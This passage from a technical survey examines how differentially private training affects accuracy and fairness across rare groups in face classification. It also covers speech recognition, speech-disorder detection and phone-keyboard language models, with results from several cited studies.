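The average loss in accuracy can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and only 500 of darker-skinned people. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and the privacy budget was below ε = 10. DP lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces, though the paper shows the size of the difference only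 in a chart.

This experiment cannot fully separate the effect of skin colour from that of the photographs' source. The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, and the darker-skinned faces came from UTKFace. Any difference in lighting, framing or image quality between the two datasets would also have made the smaller group harder to learn. In either case, the model became less accurate for people whose photographs were rare in the training data.

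Their second experiment does not have this problem. They trained an age classifier on 60,000 photographs from Diversity in Faces alone, then measured its accuracy on 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. The groups with the lowest accuracy without DP also tended to lose the most accuracy with it.

### How clipping and noise suppress rare groups

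To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov returned to MNIST and removed most of the eights, leaving 500 where there had been 5,851. They compared accuracy on eights with accuracy on twos, which the network rarely confuses with them:

| Training | Accuracy on eights | Accuracy on twos |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the eights to only 93%, but together they lowered it to 77%.

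A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, compared with about 28 of each other digit, so the network kept getting eights wrong. Wrong answers produce long gradients, which in ordinary training make up for the small number of examples. In the run without clipping or noise, the average gradient for eights started at a length of 12, while those for the other digits were below 3. After ten passes through the data, all of them were below 1.

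Clipping removes this compensation. With a clipping length of 1, an eight that the network gets badly wrong counts for no more than an ordinary two. The eights in a batch can then contribute a total length of at most about 2.3, while the twos can contribute 28. With clipping alone, the network still learns the eights, but slowly, because their gradients consistently point in their own direction. With noise alone, their gradients are long enough to stand out. With both, their gradients are short and the noise can obscure them.

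The network had 431,000 parameters and was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.8, so the noise in each step had a length of about 525. By a rough calculation, this random noise adds up to a length of about 59,000 over the roughly 12,800 steps of training. The largest possible signal, reached if every step pointed in the same direction, is 30,000 for the eights and about 350,000 for the twos. The noise is therefore twice the largest possible signal from the eights but only a sixth of that from the twos, although its length probably overstates the damage, as on CIFAR-10.

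The measured gradients are consistent with this explanation. After 60 passes through the training data with clipping and noise, the average gradient for the eights still had a norm of about 110 before clipping, compared with 11 for the common digits. The network still misclassified many eights, but clipping removed over 99% of the correction from their gradients. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but also raised ε at the same noise multiplier.

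Rarity is only one reason for long gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model with DP to classify photographs of plants and animals, and it did well on reptiles although the training set contained relatively few of them. Demelius and colleagues describe earlier work in which DP reduced accuracy more for the majority group, because its examples were more complex and had longer gradients.

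### Whether privacy makes unequal accuracy unavoidable

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove that under strict privacy there are datasets on which no accurate algorithm can avoid the problem, so replacing DP-SGD, with its clipping and noise, would not always solve it.

One of their examples makes the reason clear. Suppose that a dataset consists of many separate groups, and everyone in a group has the same correct label, either "yes" or "no". An algorithm flips each person's label with probability

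$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and then gives every group the label that most of its members have after the flips. This satisfies DP with δ = 0, because nobody can tell whether a particular person's label was flipped.

At ε = 0.1, η is 0.475, so almost half the labels are flipped. A group of 6,000 people still gets the right label practically every time, because unflipped labels are almost certain to be the majority in a group that large. A group of five gets the wrong label about 45% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If most people belong to large groups, the algorithm can have high overall accuracy and still be nearly useless for the small ones.

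Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general result, for ε below about 1.1, about algorithms that make no mistakes on any group with more than one example in the training data. On some datasets, such a private algorithm can have an overall error below 2.5% while its error on the small groups is at least 50 percentage points higher. They also prove that very strict privacy can make accuracy more equal, but only by making the model inaccurate for the large groups too.

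These results are less informative about the looser budgets common in deep learning. At ε = 3, the algorithm in the example flips fewer than 5% of labels, so it would usually be right even about a group with a single member. The gap that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured on MNIST at ε = 6.23 therefore comes more from DP-SGD than from the definition of DP. The theory also assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others. This assumption fails for faces, because a network that has learned to recognise a beard on one group of men can use much of what it learned on another.

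Sanyal and colleagues trained a network to classify gender in CelebA photographs. They used 11 other attributes to divide the photographs into up to 2,048 groups, and counted a group as small if it had fewer than 40 test images. The stricter the privacy budget, the further accuracy on the small groups fell below overall accuracy. When they repeated the comparison with a different set of 11 attributes, the groups had a similar range of sizes, but differential privacy did not cause a large gap. Group size therefore cannot fully explain the gap, and it also matters which attributes define the groups.

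### Attempts to reduce the gap

Many of the early experiments used the same training settings with and without DP. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that this was the main cause of the unequal losses, and that choosing settings specifically for the private model could avoid them. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets. For CelebA, they trained a small network to classify gender at ε = 5 and compared people with and without glasses:

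| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC | AUC gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 96.08% | 5.4 | 99.29% | 3.3 |
| DP, settings from the non-private model | 93.82% | 9.1 | 98.26% | 8.7 |
| DP, settings tuned for DP | 94.38% | 9.3 | 98.51% | 7.3 |

Tuning raised overall accuracy and reduced the AUC gap, but not the accuracy gap. By these figures, and given that 7% of the faces have glasses, the tuned private model lost about 5.3 points on people with glasses and 1.4 on everyone else. Tuning did remove the extra gap on one of the other datasets, a set of criminal records. Demelius and colleagues conclude that tuning is worth doing but is not a reliable remedy. Their ε does not account for the privacy loss from tuning.

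A variant of DP-SGD that scales all gradients down together, instead of shortening only the long ones, worked somewhat better. This keeps the relative lengths of the gradients, so difficult examples retain more of their influence. After tuning, it reached 94.58% accuracy on CelebA with a gap of 8.0 points, still well above the 5.4 points without DP. On most of the other datasets, it made little difference to fairness.

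Pretrained models may do better, but the best evidence for this comes from chest X-rays. Berrada and colleagues compared AUC across groups defined by age, sex and race in MIMIC-CXR. At ε = 8, the gaps between groups were on average about the same in the private and non-private models. This was true for both small and large groups, although the results for small groups varied more.

This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on faces. Demelius and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers from scratch, in batches of at most 512, while Berrada and colleagues used a much larger, pretrained network and very large batches. A network that starts with good features makes fewer large errors on rare examples, so clipping should remove less of what it could learn from them. However, pretraining alone is not enough, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier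 was also pretrained. Settling the question would require testing the methods of Berrada and colleagues on face data.

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) argues that DP can change fairness only by a bounded amount, so the harm may be limited for simpler models. The paper calculates its bounds for logistic regression on CelebA, with up to 182,339 training photographs and noise added once to the finished model. Those results do not carry over directly to neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

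A more direct remedy is to show the model rare groups more often. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, divided CelebA into four groups, consisting of men and women with blond or other hair. Ordinary DP-SGD includes every photograph in a batch with the same probability, p. Their version uses

$$p_g=\frac{p}{m\,q_g},$$

where m is the number of groups and q_g is the share of the photographs that belong to group g. With four groups, photographs from a group that makes up 1% of the data are 25 times as likely as average to enter a batch. Each group then supplies about the same number of images.

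At budgets between ε = 2 and ε = 12, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about eight points. The results on UTKFace were similar. A reduction this large means the gap under ordinary DP-SGD was at least 40 points, and the average accuracy hid very poor results for at least one group.

Showing rare groups more often helps ordinary networks much less, because they can memorise the few rare photographs without learning to recognise new ones. DP limits memorisation, so an improvement on the training photographs is more likely to carry over to new faces. In a separate comparison that did not require a particular ε, the method reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst-scoring CelebA group, compared with 73.0% for ordinary training with standard regularisation. On UTKFace it reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for ordinary training.

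The method requires knowing each person's group, which may itself be sensitive. It also exposes people in rare groups to more privacy loss, because training uses their photographs more often. To keep the stated guarantee valid for everyone, Kulynych and colleagues calculate ε as if every photograph had the highest sampling rate. When one group is tiny, that rate is very high, and the extra noise needed lowers accuracy substantially. This probably explains why overall accuracy fell sharply on a dataset of plants and animals with a very small group.

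### Classifiers trained on private synthetic faces

An organisation can train an image generator with DP and release synthetic faces instead of training a classifier with DP. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested whether such faces are good enough to train a classifier. They trained their generator first on 100,000 computer-rendered faces and then, with DP, on real ones. They tested classifiers trained on the synthetic faces on real photographs from CelebA and FairFace. FairFace has 108,501 photographs, with labels for seven racial groups, two genders and nine age ranges.

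| Dataset and metric | No DP | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, accuracy | 85.3% | 79.4% | 69.3% |
| CelebA, macro-F1 | 60.5% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| CelebA, AUC | 89.1% | 78.9% | 54.8% |
| FairFace, accuracy | 59.3% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| FairFace, macro-F1 | 58.1% | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| FairFace, AUC | 87.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% |

At ε = 1, accuracy on CelebA was 69.3%, but the AUC was 54.8%, which is close to guessing. Most CelebA attributes are uncommon, so a model can be right about most labels without learning much about faces. On FairFace, the classifier's average accuracy across the three tasks was 27.9%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

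These losses are far larger than the 3.5 points that Bu and colleagues lost at ε = 3 when training on the real photographs. A generator must learn how whole faces look, which is more than a private classifier needs to learn to tell the labels apart. The baselines also differ, since even without DP the classifier trained on synthetic CelebA faces scored five points below Bu and colleagues' joint network. Its images were also much smaller, at 64 by 64 pixels.

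At ε = 10, accuracy fell much more on FairFace than on CelebA. Archbold and colleagues attribute this to FairFace's greater variety of head poses, backgrounds and lighting. Because its photographs have fewer features in common, the generator has to learn more from each one, and DP limits how much it can.

Rare attributes and groups tended to lose more AUC than common ones on FairFace at ε = 10, where the correlation between a group's share of the data and its relative loss was −0.73. The correlation was close to zero on FairFace at ε = 1 (0.02), and weak on CelebA at both ε = 10 (−0.08) and ε = 1 (−0.11).

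On FairFace at ε = 1, the classifier's average AUC was 51.4%. It was close to guessing about every group, so common groups had little advantage left. The missing correlation therefore does not mean that DP had become fairer in any useful sense. Sanyal and colleagues predict this kind of equality under very strict privacy.

The strong correlation at ε = 10 also calls for some caution because it comes from only 18 groups, and the two genders are by far the largest, with about half the photographs each. Gender has only two classes, while race has seven and age has nine, so it may be easier to learn. If it is, that would produce part of the correlation even if group size had no effect. A comparison within the age groups or within the racial groups would be more convincing.

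### Whether small facial features lose more

Rarity does not explain some of the losses. Smiling is a common label in CelebA, but its AUC fell substantially. Archbold and colleagues also list Eyeglasses and Wearing Necktie as common attributes with large losses, although only 7% of the faces wear glasses. They suggest that attributes visible in a small part of the image are more fragile because they offer fewer repeated clues that could survive the noise, but they did not measure the size of these regions.

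The results of Bu and colleagues provide a rough test of whether the suggestion applies to private training in general. If it does, attributes that cover small areas, such as glasses and earrings, should lose more accuracy than those that cover much of the image. But three of the five largest losses at ε = 3 were on Wavy Hair, Brown Hair and Black Hair, and hair usually covers a large area. The other two, Wearing Earrings and Mouth Slightly Open, involve small regions, though Eyeglasses lost only 2.3 points.

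Counting lost points favours attributes that had few errors to begin with, so it also helps to compare error rates:

| Attribute | Errors without DP | Errors at ε = 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.61% | 2.94% | 4.8 times |
| Male | 2.54% | 7.95% | 3.1 times |
| Wearing Hat | 1.32% | 3.01% | 2.3 times |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 6.93% | 13.80% | 2.0 times |
| Smiling | 7.75% | 13.61% | 1.8 times |
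| Brown Hair | 12.21% | 19.87% | 1.6 times |
| Wearing Earrings | 12.44% | 19.47% | 1.6 times |
| Wavy Hair | 20.85% | 29.70% | 1.4 times |

By this measure, errors grew the most for Eyeglasses and the least for Wavy Hair among these eight attributes, which fits the suggestion better. But the next largest increases were for Male and Wearing Hat, which both depend on large parts of the image. Earrings are among the smallest features in CelebA, yet their errors grew no faster than those for Brown Hair. Neither measure shows a clear relationship between the size of a feature and its loss of accuracy.

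The suggestion could still be right for synthetic faces. A generator has to draw an earring or a glasses frame before a classifier can learn from it, and at 64 by 64 pixels such details may take up only a few pixels. Bu and colleagues trained on real photographs of 178 by 218 pixels, where the details were always present.

For classifiers trained directly on the photographs, competition between labels explains some of the largest accuracy losses better than feature size does. At ε = 8, training a separate network for each label recovered more than five points for both Wearing Earrings and Wavy Hair, although earrings are a tiny detail and hair can fill much of the picture.

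## Speech recognition and speech classification

Most people in a speech dataset contribute several recordings, and some contribute far more than others. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for two public datasets. In LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, 2,338 speakers recorded 961 hours of training audio, an average of about 25 minutes each. In the English part of Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, 34,753 speakers average 2.8 minutes, but one recorded 84 hours and another about one second.

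Speech usually calls for user-level privacy, because an example-level guarantee would give little protection to the person with 84 hours. *Sotto Voce* (Shoemate, Jett and colleagues, 2022) points out that a leak can also do lasting harm, because people can replace a stolen password but not their voice.

Speech also makes clipping harder. Most speech models take a spectrogram as input, which shows how much energy a recording has at each pitch over time. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that recordings vary in length and loudness, which produces gradients of very different lengths, so clipping shortens some recordings' gradients much more than others'. The large transformers that now dominate speech recognition add to the difficulty because some of their layers have much longer gradients than others.

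### An early attempt with 26 speakers

Shoemate's team wanted to help organisations that each have a few recordings in a language such as Dari and could train a better model together, but can't share the audio. They tested federated DP-SGD on a small network that sorts short slices of audio into 9,096 sound units, which is one part of a speech recogniser. They treated 72 minutes of audio from six LibriSpeech speakers as public and first trained the network on it without DP. They then used federated DP-SGD to train it on three private datasets. Two of these held about 85 minutes each, from 11 and 8 LibriSpeech speakers, and the third was half an hour of a lecture by one person, JB.

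The network classified 47.1% of the LibriSpeech test sounds correctly when trained on all the pooled recordings without DP, and 38.6% when trained on them with DP. The private model still did better than one trained on the public recordings alone. On JB's speech, though, it did no better than a model trained without JB's recordings. This is the expected effect of DP, since JB's unscripted lecture was unlike anything else in the data. An organisation whose speakers differ from everyone else's may therefore gain little from joining such a project.

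Differential privacy lowered accuracy by 8.5 points without providing a useful privacy guarantee. Each training step had an ε of 100, and Shoemate and colleagues say the total is too large for the model to be released. They attribute this to speech datasets, which tend to contain many hours of audio from a few people, whereas DP needs data from many people to mask each person's contribution.

### Apple's federated speech recogniser

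Pelikan's team, mostly at Apple, trained a full speech recogniser with many more speakers. Their model, a 36-layer transformer with about 250 million parameters, converts audio directly into letters. They first trained it without DP on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audio from 251 speakers, which they assumed to be public. This seed model did badly on Common Voice, where accents, microphones and background noise vary more. They then improved it by federated learning, with each of the 34,753 Common Voice speakers as one client.

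Training ran for about 2,000 rounds, each with 1,024 clients. A client trained the model for ten steps on its own recordings, clipped the resulting update and added noise before sending it. Clipping set the same maximum length for every client's update, so the person with 84 hours of audio could not move the model further in one round than anyone else could.

The table gives the word error rate (WER) on Common Voice test recordings, for the best clipping method at each noise level:

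| Model | Test WER | Points above federated, no noise | Points above central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model only | 61.2% | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| Central training, no DP | 17.8% | – | – |
| Federated, no noise | 19.1% | – | 1.3 |
| Federated, weaker noise (reported as ε = 7.2) | 20.4% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Federated, stronger noise (reported as ε = 4.5) | 23.7% | 4.6 | 5.9 |

The paper's abstract reports losses of 1.3 and 4.6 points relative to the federated model without noise, which correctly measure the effect of noise. A company that trained privately on phones instead of collecting recordings centrally would lose 2.6 or 5.9 points, because federated training raises the error rate even without noise. These figures still understate the loss a little, because tripling the batch size in central training lowered its WER to 15.6%. Against that baseline, the two losses are 4.8 and 8.1 points.

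The weaker noise caused 7% more errors than federated training without noise, and the stronger noise caused 24% more. Both private models still made about two thirds fewer errors than the seed model, which is the relevant baseline for a company that is not allowed to collect recordings.

### Clipping each layer separately

The word error rate (WER) depends heavily on how clients clip their updates. With a single limit on the length of the whole update, the weaker noise raised WER from 18.9% to 31.1%. With a separate limit for each layer, WER was only 20.4% with the same noise and privacy guarantee.

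The difference arises because the length of updates varies so much between layers. In this model, updates to the normalisation layers, which have few parameters, were about ten times as long as updates to the attention layers, which have many. Clipping the whole update shrinks every layer's update by the same factor, so the imbalance remains. But the noise is equally strong on every parameter, so it can obscure the attention layers' updates while barely affecting those of the normalisation layers.

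The server then applies LAMB, an optimiser that rescales each layer's update in proportion to the size of the layer's parameters. Without this kind of rescaling, layers with tiny updates would hardly learn. But LAMB rescales the noise along with the signal, so in a layer where noise dominates, most of the step is noise.

Per-layer clipping divides the total clipping length C among the layers. In the version that worked best, a layer with $d_h$ parameters has the limit

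$$C_h=C\sqrt{\frac{d_h}{\sum_j d_j}}.$$

The squares of these limits add up to C², so the whole update is still at most C long and ε doesn't change.

This choice also gives every layer the same worst-case ratio of noise to signal. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged update, divided by C. The noise in layer h then has length $sC\sqrt{d_h}$, and dividing this by the layer's limit leaves

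$$\frac{sC\sqrt{d_h}}{C_h}=s\sqrt{\sum_j d_j},$$

which no longer depends on the layer. For the weaker noise, s was 3 × 10⁻⁶. With about 255 million parameters, the noise in each layer was therefore about 5% as long as the longest possible signal.

A simpler version gives every layer the same clipping limit. A large feed-forward matrix has about 2.4 million parameters and a normalisation vector has 768, so the matrix's noise has a norm 55 times as large, although the same limit applies to the signal in both. This version reached a WER of 21.2%, slightly worse than 20.4% but far better than 31.1%.

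When Pelikan and colleagues added noise to one type of layer at a time, noise in the feed-forward layers raised WER the most, and noise in other layers changed it only slightly. These tests had no privacy guarantee, since the other layers received no noise. However, giving the feed-forward layers a still larger share of the clipping length did not improve the results.

Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy here. Client updates had an average length of 0.7 before clipping, and shortening them to as little as 10⁻⁸ did not hurt a model trained without noise, because the LAMB optimiser restores the size of each layer's step afterwards. Most of the accuracy loss must therefore come from noise. In the experiments on rare digits, by contrast, clipping and noise did the most harm together.

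Per-layer clipping was not new. McMahan and colleagues had tried it in 2018 on a smaller language model of an older type and reported no significant improvement. Its benefit seems to depend on how uneven the layers are, and this also varied between languages:

| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 61.2% | 27.5% | 21.2% |
| Federated, no noise | 19.1% | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| Weaker noise, one limit for the whole update | 31.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
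| Weaker noise, one limit per layer | 20.4% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

In French and German, per-layer clipping improved WER by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, because the layers were less uneven and a single limit already worked well. The French and German models also started from better seeds, which had been trained on Common Voice recordings in the same language. The better seeds can't fully explain the smaller improvement, because per-layer clipping still lowered the English model's WER from 25.1% to 22.6%, in a test with stronger noise, when its seed was trained on English Common Voice recordings.

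Pelikan's team suspect the cause is that French and German spelling is more regular than English spelling. They can't rule out a difference in sampling, since each round used about a sixth of the French and German clients but a much smaller share of the English ones.

### Privacy for users who did not take part

None of these models has the reported privacy guarantee. With the 34,753 speakers who took part, ε was about 120 million for the weaker noise and 11 million for the stronger, values too large to guarantee any privacy. The reported ε of 7.2 assumes the weaker noise and about 70 million users, and the reported 4.5 assumes the stronger noise and about 7 million. Both assume that 204,800 users take part in every round.

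The extrapolation works because training and privacy accounting depend on different quantities. Training depends on s, the noise that remains in the average. The privacy accountant needs the noise multiplier σ, which for a cohort of n clients is

$$\sigma=s\,n.$$

With s = 3 × 10⁻⁶, a cohort of 1,024 gives σ = 0.003, which is far too little noise to hide anyone's contribution. A cohort of 204,800 gives σ = 0.61. The noise in the average is the same in both cases, but each person's share of the average is 200 times smaller in the larger cohort, so the noise hides it much better. A larger population lowers ε further, because each person takes part in fewer rounds.

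With 1,024 clients and enough noise for real privacy (σ = 0.61), the model would probably have learned very little, because the noise in the average would have been almost ten times as long as the longest possible signal.

Pelikan and colleagues trained with several other noise levels. Each row below pairs the WER of a real training run with a population large enough to bring ε below 10:

| Noise in the average (s) | Test WER | ε in the actual run | Assumed users | Assumed cohort | Extrapolated ε |
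|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.2% | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 51,200 | 6.5 |
| 20 × 10⁻⁶ | 26.5% | 2.6 million | 3.5 million | 102,400 | 4.5 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 23.7% | 11 million | 7 million | 204,800 | 4.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.4% | 120 million | 70 million | 204,800 | 7.2 |

The paper also lists ε = 1.3 for the second noise level with only 1.7 million users. This is almost certainly a misprint for 13, the value it gives elsewhere for the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of rounds.

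The two headline results assume different numbers of users, so the 3.3-point difference in WER between them does not measure the effect of lowering ε from 7.2 to 4.5. With 70 million users, the weaker noise would give ε = 7.2 and the stronger noise ε = 0.75. With 7 million users, the values would be 42 and 4.5. A language with 70 million participating users could therefore have very strong privacy at a WER of 23.7%, while one with 7 million could not reach 20.4% with a meaningful guarantee.

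The calculation of ε is sound if the users exist and the server samples them at random. The WER is uncertain because Pelikan and colleagues assume that training would go just as well with 200 times as many clients per round. A much larger cohort might do better than the simulation, since doubling the cohort from 1,024 to 2,048 without noise lowered WER from 18.9% to 17.8%. Clients in the simulation also took part about 59 times each, whereas 70 million users would take part about six times each, so the training data would include many more voices.

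Other differences could lower accuracy in real use. Common Voice contributors read prepared sentences, so every recording comes with a correct transcript. People talking to their phones hesitate and interrupt themselves, and they rarely write down what they said, so a phone might have to train on a speech recogniser's transcripts, which would contain mistakes. If real users' updates were less alike than the volunteers', the useful part of the average would be smaller and the same noise would reduce accuracy more.

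Sampling phones at random is also difficult, but Pelikan and colleagues expect methods that don't need it, such as DP-FTRL, to give similar results with a somewhat larger population. The scale they assume is plausible for a large company, as they cite deployed systems with millions of users and cohorts of 150,000. A group of hospitals would have too few participants, as would most small languages.

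### Classifiers that give everyone the same answer

A failed speech classifier can be harder to notice than a failed recognition model, because a recognition model has to produce words. Wen's team trained classifiers on Common Voice to label speakers as male, female or other. They chose this task as an example of one with unequal classes and do not recommend it as an application. They used 20,000 private recordings, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

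Wen and colleagues describe the classifier as collapsing to a single answer, which it gave for 93.5% of the test recordings at ε = 0.50, averaged over several runs, and for all of them at ε = 0.12.

Their results make it possible to work out how accurate the fully collapsed model looked. If a share p of the recordings belongs to the class it always chose, its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) for that class and zero for the other two. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, so

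$$\frac13\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}=0.283,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.74. A classifier that had learned nothing about voices was therefore about 74% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a model gets right, exposes the failure, because any model that always gives the same answer scores exactly a third on three classes.

The combination of clipping and noise that suppressed rare digits in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments probably caused this collapse too. The batches here held only 32 recordings on average, while the best results on photographs came from batches of thousands. Part of the collapse may therefore be due to the training settings, and larger batches would have been a natural first fix to test.

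Wen's team instead tried to make the training signal steadier. They cut or padded each spectrogram to a fixed length, rescaled it to a standard average and spread, and gave rare classes more weight. The collapsed models above already include these changes. In a simpler test with only the male and female labels, the private models collapsed with or without these changes, giving the same answer for at least 99.7% of recordings even at ε = 2.97. Models can therefore collapse even when privacy isn't very strict.

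A further step helped more. The researchers used the private model as a teacher for a second model, the student. The student trained without DP on 5,000 other recordings, learning partly from the teacher's predicted probabilities and partly from the true labels. Releasing the student reveals nothing more about the teacher's private recordings, because its training is post-processing. In one version, the teacher also learned from extra information about each recording:

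| Model | ε | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Share of predictions in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private teacher | 0.50 | 39.0% | 39.6% | 93.5% |
| Its student | 0.50 | 46.4% | 44.5% | 89.9% |
| Student of a teacher with extra information | 0.50 | 48.7% | 46.2% | 88.0% |
| Private teacher | 0.12 | 28.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Its student | 0.12 | 32.5% | 35.4% | 98.3% |
| Student of a teacher with extra information | 0.12 | 31.2% | 34.8% | 98.8% |

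The students were better, but they still put most recordings in one class, and at ε = 0.12 they had barely recovered. It is also unclear how much they learned from the private recordings, because Wen and colleagues don't report a student trained on the 5,000 true labels alone, which might have done as well. The two-class test gives some reason to suspect this, since tripling the noise multiplier should have made the teachers less useful, yet the students' average macro-F1 stayed at about 59%. The paper also gives no macro-F1 for training without DP, so readers can't calculate how much of the loss the students recovered.

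The extra weight for rare classes also causes a problem with the privacy guarantee. The weight depends on how many recordings in the batch share a label, so adding one person's recording changes the weights, and hence the gradients, of other people's recordings. The clipped sum can then change by more than C, but Wen and colleagues calculate ε as if it could not, so the true ε may be higher than the one they report. Fixing the weights in advance, for example from public statistics, would avoid this problem.

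### Detecting speech disorders

*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024) reports better results under strict privacy. The study used about 200 hours of recordings from 2,839 German speakers, 1,979 of them for training. Some speakers had dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (damage or changes to organs such as the tongue), or a cleft lip and palate, and the rest were healthy. The classifier was an 18-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, that processed each spectrogram as a picture.

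| ε | Average accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 7.51 | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| 2.77 | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| 0.87 | 88.3% | 95.1% |

Accuracy fell by 3.8 points at ε = 7.51, the loosest privacy budget, and changed little as ε dropped to 2.77, but fell by almost six more points at ε = 0.87. The paper's abstract gives 3.85% as the maximum reduction, but this is the average over the four groups at the loosest budget. Accuracy on cleft lip and palate fell by 4.9 points at the same budget. The non-private model made so few errors that the average loss meant about five times as many.

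The averages come from four yes-or-no questions, one for each group, so plain accuracy is again a poor guide. Of the 860 test speakers, 107 had dysarthria, so always answering "no" would be 87.6% accurate. At ε = 0.87, the private model was only 85.7% accurate on this question, yet it correctly identified 87% of the people with dysarthria. Accuracy made Wen's collapsed model look better than it was, but it makes this one look worse because the cut-off was set to balance missed patients against false alarms. That cut-off is more useful for finding patients but lowers accuracy when most people are healthy.

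The task may also have been easier than diagnosis usually is. Almost all the healthy speakers were under 30 and almost all those with dysarthria or dysglossia were over 30, so a network could separate the groups partly by how old a voice sounds. This would help explain the near-perfect score without DP and the small loss at moderate noise, since age affects many voices in similar ways.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues state that their guarantee covers whole patients, which is the right unit. However, their δ of 0.001 weakens the guarantee because it is again too large, at about 2/n, where n is the number of training speakers.

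Stricter privacy also widened the differences between groups of patients. For dysarthria, the private model was 1.9 points more accurate for women than for men at ε = 7.51, and 6.5 points more accurate at ε = 0.87. Among people aged 30 to 50, accuracy fell from 99.5% without DP to 92.9% at ε = 7.51 and 72.7% at ε = 0.87. That age group had only 43 test speakers, so its figures are imprecise.

Private training is much harder with few speakers. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same type of network to detect Parkinson's disease from the speech of 100 Spanish speakers in Colombia, half of whom had the disease. Accuracy fell from 81.8% without DP to 69.5% at ε = 7.42, a loss of 12 points, compared with under four on the German data at a similar ε. At ε = 2.51, accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

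Pretraining on speech instead of photographs recovered most of the loss. After the network had learned to tell male from female voices in 363 hours of English LibriSpeech audio, it reached 78.8% at ε = 4.39. LibriSpeech differed from the private data in language, task and speakers' health, but the network still learned to process voices from it. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test set had only 20 speakers, each counting for five percentage points. The non-private baseline also had no speech pretraining, so the remaining three-point gap may understate the loss from DP.

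## Phone keyboards and language models

The model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard works best when it is trained on real typing, which includes private messages and searches. One person types thousands of words, so the right guarantee is user-level privacy. Keyboards also have millions of users, which makes them one of the easiest settings for federated DP.

### Next-word prediction with 763,430 users

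McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, introduced DP-FedAvg on this task. They used public Reddit posts by 763,430 people, with 1,600 words from each. Their network had 1.35 million parameters and chose the next word from a list of 10,000. The table gives its accuracy after 5,000 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁹:

| Average cohort | Noise in the average, per coordinate | Accuracy | Loss (points) | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users |
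|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 17.62% | – | No privacy | No privacy |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 17.49% | 0.13 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,667 | 0.006 | 17.04% | 0.58 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| 1,250 | 0.012 | 16.33% | 1.29 | 2.0 | 0.99 |

Even without DP, accuracy is low because people could often have typed any of several words next. At ε = 4.6, DP reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but the private model needed about 60 times as much computation as the non-private one to reach 17.5%, mostly because each round used 5,000 people instead of 100. With only 100 people per round, the noise needed for real privacy would have destroyed the model's accuracy.

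McMahan and colleagues estimated the private accuracies from runs with 100 users per round and the same noise in the average. They tested this shortcut at the strongest noise level, where cohorts of 100 and 1,250 users gave almost identical accuracy throughout training. Pelikan's team later used the same shortcut for speech.

They also observed that a model trained on public social media posts was 2.5 points less accurate on keyboard text than one trained on more representative data. That loss is about 19 times the 0.13 points lost to DP. The two figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that avoiding private data can reduce accuracy far more than training on it with DP.

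Noise pushed image classifiers towards common classes, but McMahan and colleagues found little sign that it pushed the language model towards common words until the noise was strong enough to lower overall accuracy. Even then, the noisy model favoured common words no more than other models of similar accuracy did.

### Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty private models that Google launched in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The models had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and were pretrained on public web text. Each training round used at least 6,500 phones.

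Google compared the new models with older ones in live use. In three populations, the older next-word model was a neural network trained without DP:

| Population | Estimated users | Approximate ε | Change in accuracy | Change in share of suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 13 million | 11 | +0.11% | −0.39% |
| English, United States, with secure aggregation | 13 million | 4.5 | +0.15% | −0.30% |
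| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 6 | +0.29% | +0.18% |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 10 | +0.40% | +0.19% |

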